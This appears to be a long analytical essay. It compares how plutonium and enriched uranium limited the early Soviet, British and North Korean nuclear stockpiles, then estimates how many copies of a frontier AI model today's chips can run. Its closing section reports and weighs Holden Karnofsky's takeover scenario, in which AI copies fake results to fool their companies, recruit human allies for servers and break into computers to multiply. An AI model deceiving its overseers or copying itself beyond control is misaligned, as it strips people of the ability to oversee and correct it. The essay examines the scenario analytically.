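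According to the November report, workers would rebuild 29 bombs of the first type, the RDS-1, as a newer type, the RDS-2. Zavalishin says that the factory's three December bombs were also RDS-1s, which would make at least 32. Perhaps the 29 included only the bombs that existed when the report was written.

Western estimates were lower. Norris and colleagues later put the Soviet stockpile at 5 bombs in 1950 and 25 in 1951, compared with 11 and about 35 in the documents. The documents are more trustworthy here because the officials who wrote them were reporting to Stalin's government on bombs that its inspectors could count.

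The evidence for 1955 is weaker. A table in Zavalishin gives 200 bombs for that year, but some of its later figures, such as 39,197 for 1985, are identical to Western estimates, so the 200 may well be a Western estimate too. The November 1951 report gives targets of 40 bombs for 1952 and 50 for 1953, but the published version leaves out the targets for 1954 and 1955. If the Soviet Union had met both known targets and then kept making 50 bombs a year, it would have had about 225 by the end of 1955, less any used in tests.

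### Plutonium sets the pace

These bomb counts closely track Diakov's plutonium figures. The table below assumes that 13 percent of the plutonium was lost in separation and that each bomb needed 6.2 kilograms, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The published version of Stalin's 1949 plan leaves out the actual amount per bomb.

| End of year | Total plutonium made | Bombs possible | Bombs made, including those tested |
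|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 35 kg | 5 | 3 |
| 1950 | 104 kg | 15 | 12 |
| 1951 | 315 kg | 44 | 38 |
| 1952 | 622 kg | 87 | 78 (planned) |
| 1953 | 941 kg | 132 | 128 (planned) |

In mid-1947 the United States had only about a quarter of its plutonium in bombs, whereas at the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had used enough for 38 of a possible 44 bombs. Soviet reactors were then making about 20 kilograms of plutonium a month, and the fuel had to cool for at least a month before separation could begin. Two months' output would account for the other six bombs.

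Fissile material therefore probably set the limit on the number of Soviet bombs in these years. The Soviet Union could avoid the American shortage of parts partly because it made so little plutonium. Two pilot plants could keep up with a reactor that supplied a few bombs a year, but they might not have kept up with Hanford's output. The government also planned ahead, with a November 1951 report calling for two more bomb factories by 1955 and a decision that December to enlarge the existing one.

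The planned figures for 1952 and 1953 are less certain. The 40 bombs planned for 1952 included 24 RDS-2s, and workers were due to rebuild 19 old RDS-1s as RDS-2s that year. If the 24 included the 19 rebuilt bombs, the stockpile would have grown by only 21. The plutonium made in 1952 was enough for about 43 new bombs, which makes it more likely that all 40 were additions but doesn't prove it.

Better designs did more to raise the bombs' yield and reduce their weight than to increase their number. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program*, Beria had kept improvements out of the first test device, insisting on an exact copy of the American design. The RDS-1 weighed 4.6 tonnes and had a yield of 18.5 kilotons, according to the November 1951 report. The RDS-2, tested in September 1951, weighed 3.1 tonnes and had twice the yield.

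More than two years passed between the first and second tests, and Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the gap to the inefficient and dangerous production system that the rush to a first bomb had created. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of plutonium workers received high doses of radiation, and that half of them were girls and young women. In March 1949, before the first test, the government had also postponed the deadline for the RDS-2 by a year so that the designers could concentrate on other bombs. But production continued between the tests, and the Soviet Union had built 11 bombs for its stockpile by the end of 1950, so a count of tests would miss most of the arsenal's growth.

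### Stores, crews and the Tu-4

For the first few years the armed forces were not ready to take the bombs. When the factory began deliveries, the army had no special units to store, maintain or assemble atomic weapons. KB-11 kept the plutonium cores and initiators in an underground concrete vault at Sarov and the other parts in earth-covered bunkers. State security ministry troops guarded them.

KB-11 had to train the soldiers itself. In October 1951 its head ordered six-month courses for officers and senior enlisted men, and the first 40 students started in early 1952. They learned to assemble the explosive charge, fit the electrical systems and put the whole bomb together. In October 1952 the bureau set up a department to maintain the stored bombs, move them by road and rail, and prepare them for use away from Sarov. The American army began forming its own assembly battalion about a year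 after the first American test.

The Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the American B-29, was to carry the bombs. By the end of 1951 the air force had prepared seven Tu-4s and their crews for atomic bombs, about one crew for every five bombs. According to the November report, a training unit of 22 aircraft, including those seven, was expected by June 1952. The unit's base was at Balbasovo in Belarus, more than 800 kilometres from the bombs at Sarov. The Soviet Union therefore didn't have anything like an atomic bomber force until mid-1952 at the earliest, nearly three years after the test. Kampani's average for the first five nuclear powers is much shorter, at about five months.

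A Tu-4 could fly roughly 5,000 kilometres with a bomb. London is about 2,000 kilometres from Balbasovo, so the aircraft could reach Britain, including the American bomber bases there, and return. It could reach the United States only on a one-way flight. Seattle, about 4,000 kilometres from Anadyr in the far north-east of Siberia, was within that range, but most of the large cities farther east were at or beyond the limit.

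Soviet crews gained experience over the next few years. A Tu-4 had dropped the RDS-3 in its October 1951 test, and in September 1954 another dropped a bomb of about 40 kilotons during an army exercise at Totskoye, near the southern Urals. Custody of the weapons seems to have changed more slowly. In March 1955 the nuclear industry set up a directorate to handle complete weapons, and the directorate did not pass to the defence ministry until November 1957.

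### The American reaction

In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most likely by mid-1953. On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Alaska picked up radioactive debris, and on 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb, according to EBSCO's *First Soviet Nuclear Weapon Test*.

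The United States reacted long before the Soviet Union had a usable nuclear force. Truman approved increased production of fissile material that autumn, when the Soviet Union had at most two bombs and no trained crews. The test also started an argument about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build one. Most of them thought the United States should never build it, because its power would have no limit and it would mainly kill civilians. They also thought American atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and several influential physicists argued that letting the Soviet Union get the weapon first would be intolerable.

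On 31 January 1950, at a final meeting that lasted only a few minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said they could, and he sided with those who wanted the United States to build one.

The first Soviet test mattered to Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb because it showed that Soviet scientists and factories could do what the Americans had done, and sooner than expected. It was reasonable to assume that they could also build a hydrogen bomb. The size of the Soviet stockpile had little bearing on that question. The assumption was correct. In June 1948 Stalin had ordered KB-11 to set up a group of 20 scientists and engineers to work on a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton device that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 one of its aircraft dropped a true two-stage hydrogen bomb with a yield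 of 1.6 megatons. Truman's decision did not start the Soviet programme, although a decision against the bomb might have affected how hard Stalin pushed it.

### Why NSC-68 chose 1954

On the same day, Truman asked for a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. Officials from the State and Defense departments, led by Paul Nitze, completed the resulting secret report, NSC-68, in April 1950. NSC-68 argued for a large and rapid military build-up and named 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

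NSC-68 based the date on an estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an arsenal. The CIA and other agencies had estimated that known or suspected Soviet plants could make 200 bombs by mid-1954. NSC-68 assumed that 40 to 60 percent of these would reach their targets, similar to the 48 percent that American planners had assumed for their own bombs in 1945. About 100 bombs would then hit American targets, enough to seriously damage the country, especially in a surprise attack.

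We can now compare the forecasts with the Soviet documents. The Soviet figures below for the end of 1952 and 1953 are plans, and the figure for the end of 1954 adds the 54 bombs that Stalin's 1949 plan set for that year.

| Middle of year | American forecast | Soviet stockpile six months earlier | Soviet stockpile six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 11 | 35 |
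| 1952 | 45–90 | 35 | 75 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 75 | 125 |
| 1954 | 200 | 125 | about 180 |

The forecasts were good, given how little the analysts could see. They were somewhat too high for 1950 and 1951, about right for 1952 and 1953 if the Soviet factories met their targets, and perhaps a third too high for 1954. The same agencies had been wrong by years about the date of the first bomb. Once they knew that the Soviet Union had a working reactor and bomb design, they only had to estimate how fast its plants could grow, which they did much better.

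American estimates of Soviet delivery capability were less accurate. NSC-68 said the Soviet Union had more than enough aircraft to carry its bombs. The Soviet Union did have hundreds of Tu-4s, but in April 1950 it had not yet formed the special unit to carry atomic bombs. Even in 1954, a Tu-4 could reach the United States only on a one-way flight. The Tu-95, which could strike much of the country and return, did not enter service until 1956.

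Truman first asked what NSC-68 would cost, and he approved its conclusions only in September 1950, three months after the Korean War began.

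## Britain after 1952 and North Korea after 2006: growth with few production plants

Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. Its air force received the first bombs thirteen months later but had no operational aircraft to carry them until 1955. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 and had probably assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026. Both countries began with a single small source of plutonium, and the number of bombs each built seems to have depended mainly on how much fissile material it had. The evidence is much better for Britain, which has published part of its accounts, than for North Korea, where outsiders rely largely on satellite images.

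### Plutonium from two reactors

British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but the United States ended the cooperation in 1946, and in January 1947 a small cabinet committee decided that Britain would build its own. The plutonium came from two reactors, the Windscale Piles, on the coast of north-west England at a site later renamed Sellafield. A plant there separated the plutonium, and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, west of London, made it into cores.

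The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) lists these deliveries by financial year. Aldermaston sent some plutonium back in workshop residues, and Windscale recovered it and delivered it again. The running total below subtracts these returns to avoid counting the same plutonium twice.

| Year to 31 March | Delivered to Aldermaston | Sent back | Running total | Bombs possible at 6.2 kg each |
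|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 20.3 kg | 0 | 20 kg | 3 |
| 1954 | 89.9 kg | 6.7 kg | 104 kg | 16 |
| 1955 | 72.9 kg | 4.6 kg | 172 kg | 27 |
| 1956 | 75.0 kg | 8.8 kg | 238 kg | 38 |
| 1957 | 90.6 kg | 11.2 kg | 317 kg | 51 |
| 1958 | 115.2 kg | 20.0 kg | 413 kg | 66 |

The last column does not subtract the plutonium used in tests. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) counts 45 British tests between 1952 and 1991 and puts the average at 4.4 kilograms of plutonium per test, or about 200 kilograms in total. If a third of those tests took place before April 1958, they used about 66 kilograms, which would leave enough for 55 Nagasaki-type bombs.

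The ministry's account doesn't give the number of bombs Britain built. *RAF Revives Its Nuclear Legacy*, an article on the aviation website BoltFlight, gives a total of 58 for the first model, Blue Danube. That is very close to 55, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Blue Danube had a core of plutonium and uranium-235, so it may have needed less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb, and some of the 58 may have been built after March 1958. Still, if the website's figure is even roughly right, Britain turned most of its plutonium into bombs, like the Soviet Union and unlike the United States in 1947.

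The main weakness of the plutonium figures is gaps in the early records. The ministry found that 370 kilograms of plutonium had reached Aldermaston from sites its records don't identify, mostly because of these gaps. If all of it had arrived before 1958, the total in the table would nearly double. But the ministry considers Sellafield's accounts good for every period, so the figures for deliveries from Windscale are probably sound and the doubt concerns plutonium from elsewhere.

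For four years the Piles supplied between 73 and 91 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 11 to 14 bombs. Britain needed about four years after its first test to accumulate 275 kilograms of separated plutonium. The Soviet Union, which had ordered three larger reactors before its first test, needed a little over two years.

Britain's next reactors started up at Calder Hall, next to Windscale, in 1956 and at Chapelcross, in southern Scotland, in 1958. Each site eventually had four reactors that made both electricity and plutonium. In 1957 a fire in one of the two Piles ended production at both. If it had broken out in 1955, Britain would have had no working production reactor for about a year. Deliveries to Aldermaston rose despite the fire, to 155 kilograms in the year to March 1959 and 272 kilograms two years later.

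### Bombs before bombers

The first atomic bombs for the Royal Air Force (RAF) reached its base at Wittering, in eastern England, on 7 and 14 November 1953, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1953*. The history website Weapons and Warfare describes a single bomb arriving on 7 November and its radioactive core about a week later. Britain's first stockpile may therefore have been one bomb rather than the two that the museum's wording suggests.

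The RAF could not have used the bomb when it was ready, because the aircraft designed to carry it were not ready yet. The government's 1946 specification for the bomb fixed the size of its casing, and IRGON's *Blue Danube* (2025) explains that the same dimensions went into the specification for the new Valiant, Vulcan and Victor bombers. This spared Britain the trouble the Americans had with the B-45, which could not hold the bomb, but it also made the force dependent on the new aircraft.

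Wikipedia's *Blue Danube (nuclear weapon)* dates the first suitably equipped aircraft to 1954, when the RAF set up a special flight at Wittering to bring the bomb and the Valiant into service together. The first operational Valiant did not arrive until 15 June 1955, nineteen months after the first bomb. A Valiant first dropped a live atomic bomb in October 1956, at the Maralinga test range in South Australia.

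Fissile material therefore limited the British arsenal at the time of the first test, when Aldermaston had received enough for at most three bombs and was about to explode one of them. From November 1953 until the summer of 1955, the lack of suitable aircraft limited Britain's ability to use its bombs. By March 1955 it had enough plutonium for more than 20 bombs, even after allowing for tests, but no operational bomber that could carry one. The Soviet Union had a similar delay earlier with its Tu-4s.

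Once the Valiants entered service, material probably became the main limit again. Wikipedia attributes the failure to develop more powerful versions of Blue Danube, some of up to 40 kilotons, largely to a scarcity of fissile material. A shortage of other parts may also have slowed production, since BoltFlight describes the bomb as handcrafted and unreliable. But Britain built close to the number of bombs that its fissile material allowed, so a long shortage of parts like the American one is unlikely.

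### Capenhurst and the American uranium

Enriched uranium is harder to track. The ministry's second account, *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), is only six pages long. IPFM reports that it gives totals of 26.36 tonnes acquired since the 1940s and 4.72 tonnes removed, but no annual figures, enrichment levels or breakdown between weapons and submarine fuel. The ministry withheld these details to protect information about its warhead designs and submarine performance. Its inspectors also found 220 kilograms more uranium in store than the records could explain.

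Britain made its own highly enriched uranium at Capenhurst, in north-west England, between 1954 and 1962. IPFM estimated that the plant produced 9 to 12.5 tonnes in total, assuming that its capacity began at 125,000 separative work units a year and expanded to 400,000 between 1956 and 1959. Earlier outside estimates were 4 to 5 tonnes. IPFM's range fits the official total of 26 tonnes, because the United States seems to have supplied at least 14 tonnes, leaving about 12 for Capenhurst.

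On IPFM's assumptions, Capenhurst would have made about three-tenths of its uranium, or roughly 3 tonnes, by the end of 1957. That is about 50 kilograms for every Blue Danube, a supply that people would hardly have called scarce. The plant probably took longer to reach full output at high enrichment than IPFM assumed, partly because it first had to fill its own equipment with uranium. IPFM also warns that public information is too limited for an accurate estimate and that some of the product may have been below weapon grade. The total for 1954 to 1962 is therefore more reliable than any figure for 1957.

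In 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed them to exchange nuclear materials. Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. Capenhurst would have needed about four years to make that much weapon-grade uranium at the full capacity IPFM gives for it. The uranium would have been enough for 300 to 500 thermonuclear weapons of medium yield, at 15 to 25 kilograms each. Britain built far fewer, and could also use the uranium in submarines.

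Britain could make the trade because it had plenty of plutonium by then. It was gaining reactors as it built power stations, and deliveries to Aldermaston, including plutonium bound for the United States, reached almost 2 tonnes in the year to March 1969, seventeen times the figure for 1957–58. Three-quarters of the plutonium traded went in a batch that included some from civil power stations. In 1964 the United States promised not to use plutonium from those stations in weapons.

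The exchange soon affected British production. In June 1962, two years after it began, a junior minister told Parliament that Britain now had enough enriched uranium to cut Capenhurst's output, and that supplies were "fully adequate" for its nuclear deterrent (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1962 vol 661 cc156-7W*, 1962). The prospect of more American uranium probably explains much of this confidence.

Another transfer could change estimates of the early stockpile. The plutonium account records 470 kilograms received from the United States and the same amount sent there, but the details remain classified. IPFM suggests that one country may have lent plutonium to the other. The amount is slightly more than Windscale's total deliveries up to March 1958, so if Britain borrowed it early, it could have doubled its number of bombs while the loan lasted.

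Fissile material seems to have stopped limiting the British arsenal in the early 1960s. By 2010 the government had capped the stockpile at 225 warheads. The military had 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, and IPFM estimated that 225 warheads and a working reserve would need slightly more than 1 tonne.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea made the plutonium for its first test in a small reactor at Yongbyon. In June 2008, less than two years after that test, it reportedly declared a stock of 37 kilograms, enough for six bombs containing 6 kilograms each or nine containing 4 kilograms each.

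The stock has hardly grown since. An IPFM appendix to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an estimate of about 40 kilograms at the beginning of 2025. North Korea unloaded fuel from the reactor in 2009, 2016 and 2018, but it also carried out further tests in 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a higher estimate of 66 to 81 kilograms. The difference is about what six tests would have used at 5 or 6 kilograms each, so NTI may not have subtracted that material.

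Testing can use a large share of a small stockpile of fissile material. If each of North Korea's six test devices used 5 kilograms of plutonium, the tests consumed about 30 kilograms, or more than 40 percent of what the country had separated. Six American tests would have made little difference to the US stockpile of 1955. Some of the later North Korean devices may have used uranium instead, which would have saved plutonium for other bombs. The last test, in September 2017, was the largest, with an estimated yield of 100 to 370 kilotons.

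North Korea's Yongbyon reactor still adds about one bomb's worth of plutonium at a time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the latest round of separation yielded 4 to 6 kilograms. Britain's Windscale site produced that much every two to four weeks in its first full year.

### The enrichment plants

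North Korea could get around this limit by enriching uranium. In 2010 it revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and it later began operating a second, undeclared plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The IAEA has asked for information about the enrichment programme but received none, and it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

CSIS, an American think tank, used satellite images to date the start of construction on a third plant, at Yongbyon, to mid-December 2024. The building looked largely complete from the outside by early June 2025. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, toured it on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs, which the IAEA matched to satellite images taken during construction. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the agency concluded that the building had centrifuges on two floors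 and room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January.

VERTIC, a British research group that specialises in checking arms agreements, estimates that the three sites together now have a capacity of about 90,900 separative work units a year (cited in IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). That capacity would allow North Korea to make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 15 warheads at 25 kilograms each or 31 at 12 kilograms. It is slightly below the 100,000 to 150,000 units that outside experts estimate Capenhurst had when it opened.

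The plants could make the full 375 kilograms only if every centrifuge produced weapon-grade uranium all year. A photograph can show that a centrifuge is in place, but not whether it is spinning or what it is producing. In Seoul in April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said he expected a significant increase in capacity, but Euronews (2026) reports that he called the effect on production "not easy to calculate" without a visit.

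### Sixty warheads, or material for ninety

Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads and had enough material for at least 90. Other estimates vary widely. Grossi spoke in April of a few dozen warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites experts who think North Korea has assembled about 50 and has material for up to 90. Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a South Korean think tank's much higher estimate.

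Nobody outside North Korea has counted its warheads or its uranium, so both SIPRI numbers are estimates. The 90 is the number of bombs the country's fissile material could make, and the 60 is a judgement about how many of them exist. That judgement draws on what analysts know of the country's missiles and forces as well as its material.

Uranium accounts for most of the uncertainty. The IPFM appendix estimates 330 to 1,860 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025. The table shows how many warheads each end of that range would allow, plus ten for the 40 kilograms of plutonium at 4 kilograms each.

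| Highly enriched uranium | At 12 kg per warhead | At 25 kg per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 330 kg | 37 warheads | 23 warheads |
| 1,860 kg | 165 warheads | 84 warheads |

If the lowest estimate is right, North Korea could not have built 60 warheads, and SIPRI's figure for assembled warheads is too high. If the highest is right and each warhead uses little fissile material, even the South Korean estimate of 150 is possible. North Korea would easily have enough material for 90 warheads only if it has a good deal of uranium and uses much less than 25 kilograms in each.

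The range is so wide mainly because of North Korea's undeclared plants. The IPFM appendix lists a capacity of 8,000 to 16,000 units a year for the original plant at Yongbyon. At VERTIC's rate of about 242 units per kilogram, a plant of that size could have made roughly 460 to 925 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from 2011 to 2024. The highest estimate, 1,860 kilograms, is therefore possible only if at least one other plant ran for years. The lowest implies that Yongbyon spent much of its time idle or making reactor fuel.

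Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea estimated to possess up to 50 nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that SIPRI's estimate of North Korea's arsenal rose from up to 30 warheads in 2023 to up to 50 in 2024. Twenty more uranium warheads would have needed at least 240 kilograms of uranium in a year, several times what the original Yongbyon plant could make. Part of the increase probably came from a reassessment of existing warheads.

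### What limits North Korea now

Several things could explain why North Korea has assembled fewer warheads than its material allows. Some uranium is always still being processed, as some plutonium was in the Soviet Union in 1951. The government may be saving material for thermonuclear weapons, which need more uranium. They would also use 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium each, so its plutonium would run out after 10 to 13 weapons. Or its workshops may not be able to make the other parts fast enough.

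Older estimates give some evidence against a serious shortage of parts. The 2021 estimate of 10 to 20 assembled weapons was about 30 weapons below what the material then allowed, and the gap in SIPRI's latest figures is also about 30. If both sets of estimates are right, North Korea assembled about nine warheads a year and kept up with its supply of new material. But different analysts made the two sets of estimates and may have used different assumptions, so the similar gaps could be a coincidence.

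North Korea's decision to build another enrichment plant also suggests that its government considers material the main limit. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in April 2026 that the plant was meant to increase production for the stockpile, and the Congressional Research Service says that fissile material largely determines how many warheads a country can build. This evidence is limited, because a government that expects to fix its workshops before a new plant opens has good reason to order the plant while the workshops are still the main limit. The United States ordered two new reactors in 1947, when most of its plutonium was not in bombs.

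Plutonium probably limited the number of North Korean bombs from 2006 until enriched uranium became available in the years after 2010, and uranium has probably been the main limit since. If the enrichment plants reach the output VERTIC estimates, they will supply material for 15 to 31 warheads a year. Workshops have been assembling about nine a year, so assembly could soon become the main limit unless it speeds up considerably.

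North Korea has more than 100 launchers for one type of medium-range missile alone, the Hwasong-7, so it probably has enough missiles to threaten South Korea and Japan with all its warheads. It has also displayed a series of intercontinental missiles since 2017, but Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has produced an operational nuclear warhead for any of them. They also think nearly all of its warheads are single-stage weapons of lower yield and only a few are thermonuclear. For an attack on an American city, warheads that work on a long-range missile may still be scarcer than the uranium to put in them.

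## How many copies of a frontier AI model the available chips can run

A developer can run as many copies of a trained frontier model as its chips can handle. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough chips for its models to do the work of about 7 million people on the tasks they could manage. A year later the group estimated that the memory chips shipped by the end of 2027 would be enough to run 33 to 171 million copies of the most capable models at once. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because AI companies keep their models' sizes secret and the computing a copy needs varies greatly between tasks.

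The AI counterpart of the bomb formula is:

copies = tokens the chips can produce per second ÷ tokens each copy uses per second

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. If a data centre can produce 1 million tokens a second and each copy produces 50 a second, the data centre can run 20,000 copies.

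The number of copies that a given set of chips can run depends on how fast each copy works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The same chips could run about 50 million copies at human speed.

### Why memory matters as well as processing speed

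A model's weights are stored in the chips' memory, and the processors must read them again for each token the model generates. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this reading takes for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds.

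If the rack served only a few users, its processors would spend most of their time waiting for data. It therefore handles many requests together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every user. By Epoch AI's figures, going from 100 users to 870 makes each step about 40 percent longer but produces nearly nine times as many tokens per step.

The chips also store the results of their calculations on each user's text so far, known as the KV cache. This takes up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, and users can't share it. At that length, processing speed becomes the limit above about 870 users, and adding more only slows everyone down. With texts of 25,000 tokens, this happens above about 130 users.

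Either memory or processing power can therefore limit how many copies the chips can run. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 50 percent more calculations a second than the older GB200 rack, but it moves data at the same speed. When data speed is the limit, the extra processing power adds little, just as extra plutonium added little to the American arsenal in 1946.

Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 real tests of a nearly identical model and reduced its estimate for one GB200 rack from more than 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. It then multiplied this rate by the number of racks in the world at the end of 2025, about 48,000 of both types. The last column below applies the copy formula with 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI considers the slowest acceptable speed for a user.

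| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips running the same model can support 40 times fewer copies in the bottom row than in the top row. The bottom row is closer to the work of an AI agent on a long programming task, which may have to keep a large amount of code in context. These Blackwell chips made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the worldwide total would be higher. But Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the best models of its time, and larger models would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

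### How much text a day's work takes

A more useful comparison with human workers is based on the number of tokens a model needs to do a day's work. Epoch AI did this in its estimate for OpenAI, using GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025.

The estimate began with press reports, which implied that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI used about 44 percent of this, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models rather than train them or do experiments. Chips seldom reach their maximum speed when running models, and Epoch AI assumed that these ran at 5 to 30 percent of it. That gave about 10²⁵ operations a day (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

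Epoch AI also estimated the output from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, came to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for companies that paid to use the models directly raised the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave about 19 trillion.

People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by that figure gives the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed many more tokens than a person for the same work. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour. At that rate, a full working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

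Epoch AI combined these approaches into a central estimate of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by a guess at that of the human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by the figures in its article it is 60 or 70 times smaller.

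The estimate shows how much work the chips could support on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 could not do every task in most jobs. The range of tasks that AI models can do has grown since.

### Karnofsky's argument about takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that large numbers of copies could make AI dangerous even if no copy was more capable than a person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined that around 2036 a developer would train the first AI system that could do more or less any job a person can do remotely from a computer.

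He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit such an early date. Training the system would take 10³⁰ operations, and running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. With the same amount of computing it had used for training, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

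Karnofsky thought that copies with ordinary human ability could overpower humanity if they worked together. He left aside why they would want to. Earlier writers on AI takeover had mostly imagined a superintelligence that could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone it talked to. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the chips they had, so their numbers might reach billions.

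One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replied that the copies might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or fake results so that a company believed they were still doing their jobs. He called this part speculative, and it is much less certain than the arithmetic. The copies would have to do this undetected while running on computers that people controlled.

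He also considered a world in which people deliberately ran only a few copies. A single system could still make many copies of itself if it broke into enough servers or found someone to rent them. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If that is right, the danger depends on how many copies the developer chooses to run, how many chips exist, and how well their owners protect them.

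A huge number of copies might achieve less than the same number of people with different skills and experience, or might struggle to work together. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress by millions of virtual researchers may depend on how well they can divide up a problem and recombine the results. Copies attempting a takeover would face the same difficulty, though perhaps less in tasks they could do independently, such as breaking into many separate computers.

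Others have made similar calculations. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes an estimate that the developer of GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the computers used to train a much more powerful future model to be able to run millions of copies of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that each copy might work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, although slow software or physical processes could hold it back.

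### From 10²⁶ operations to a workforce

Karnofsky's method gives a much smaller workforce for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a US executive order began to apply special rules to AI models. Suppose that the model needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the middle of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, and 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day's work:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ per token ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ tokens

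2.9 × 10¹⁴ tokens ÷ 0.8 to 8 million per day ≈ 36 to 360 million working days

That comes to roughly 100,000 to 1 million worker-years if a worker-year is 365 days, as for a copy that works every day, or 140,000 to 1.4 million if it is 250 days, as for a human employee.

Karnofsky's 300 million copies seem to do 300 to 3,000 times as much work. The real difference is larger, because he assumed that each copy would work three eight-hour shifts a day.

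| | Karnofsky's example | Training run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 10³⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations for eight hours' work | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ to 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Worker-years from the training compute | 950 million | 100,000 to 1 million |

His guess about the computing power needed to run a copy was close to the upper end of the range for GPT-5, so almost all of the difference comes from the training run, which was 10,000 times as large. He was also describing workers that could do any remote job, whereas the token figures for GPT-5 come from software tasks.

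According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 10²⁶ operations to 10³⁰ would take a little under six years. The number of copies would grow by less than the 10,000-fold increase in training compute, because larger training runs usually produce larger models, which need more computing power to run. Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers usually increase the number of weights and the amount of training data by the same factor. A training run 10,000 times as large would then produce a model that has 100 times as many weights and needs 100 times as many operations per token. The same calculation would give 10 to 100 million worker-years, well short of Karnofsky's figure, unless developers found more efficient ways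 to run the model.

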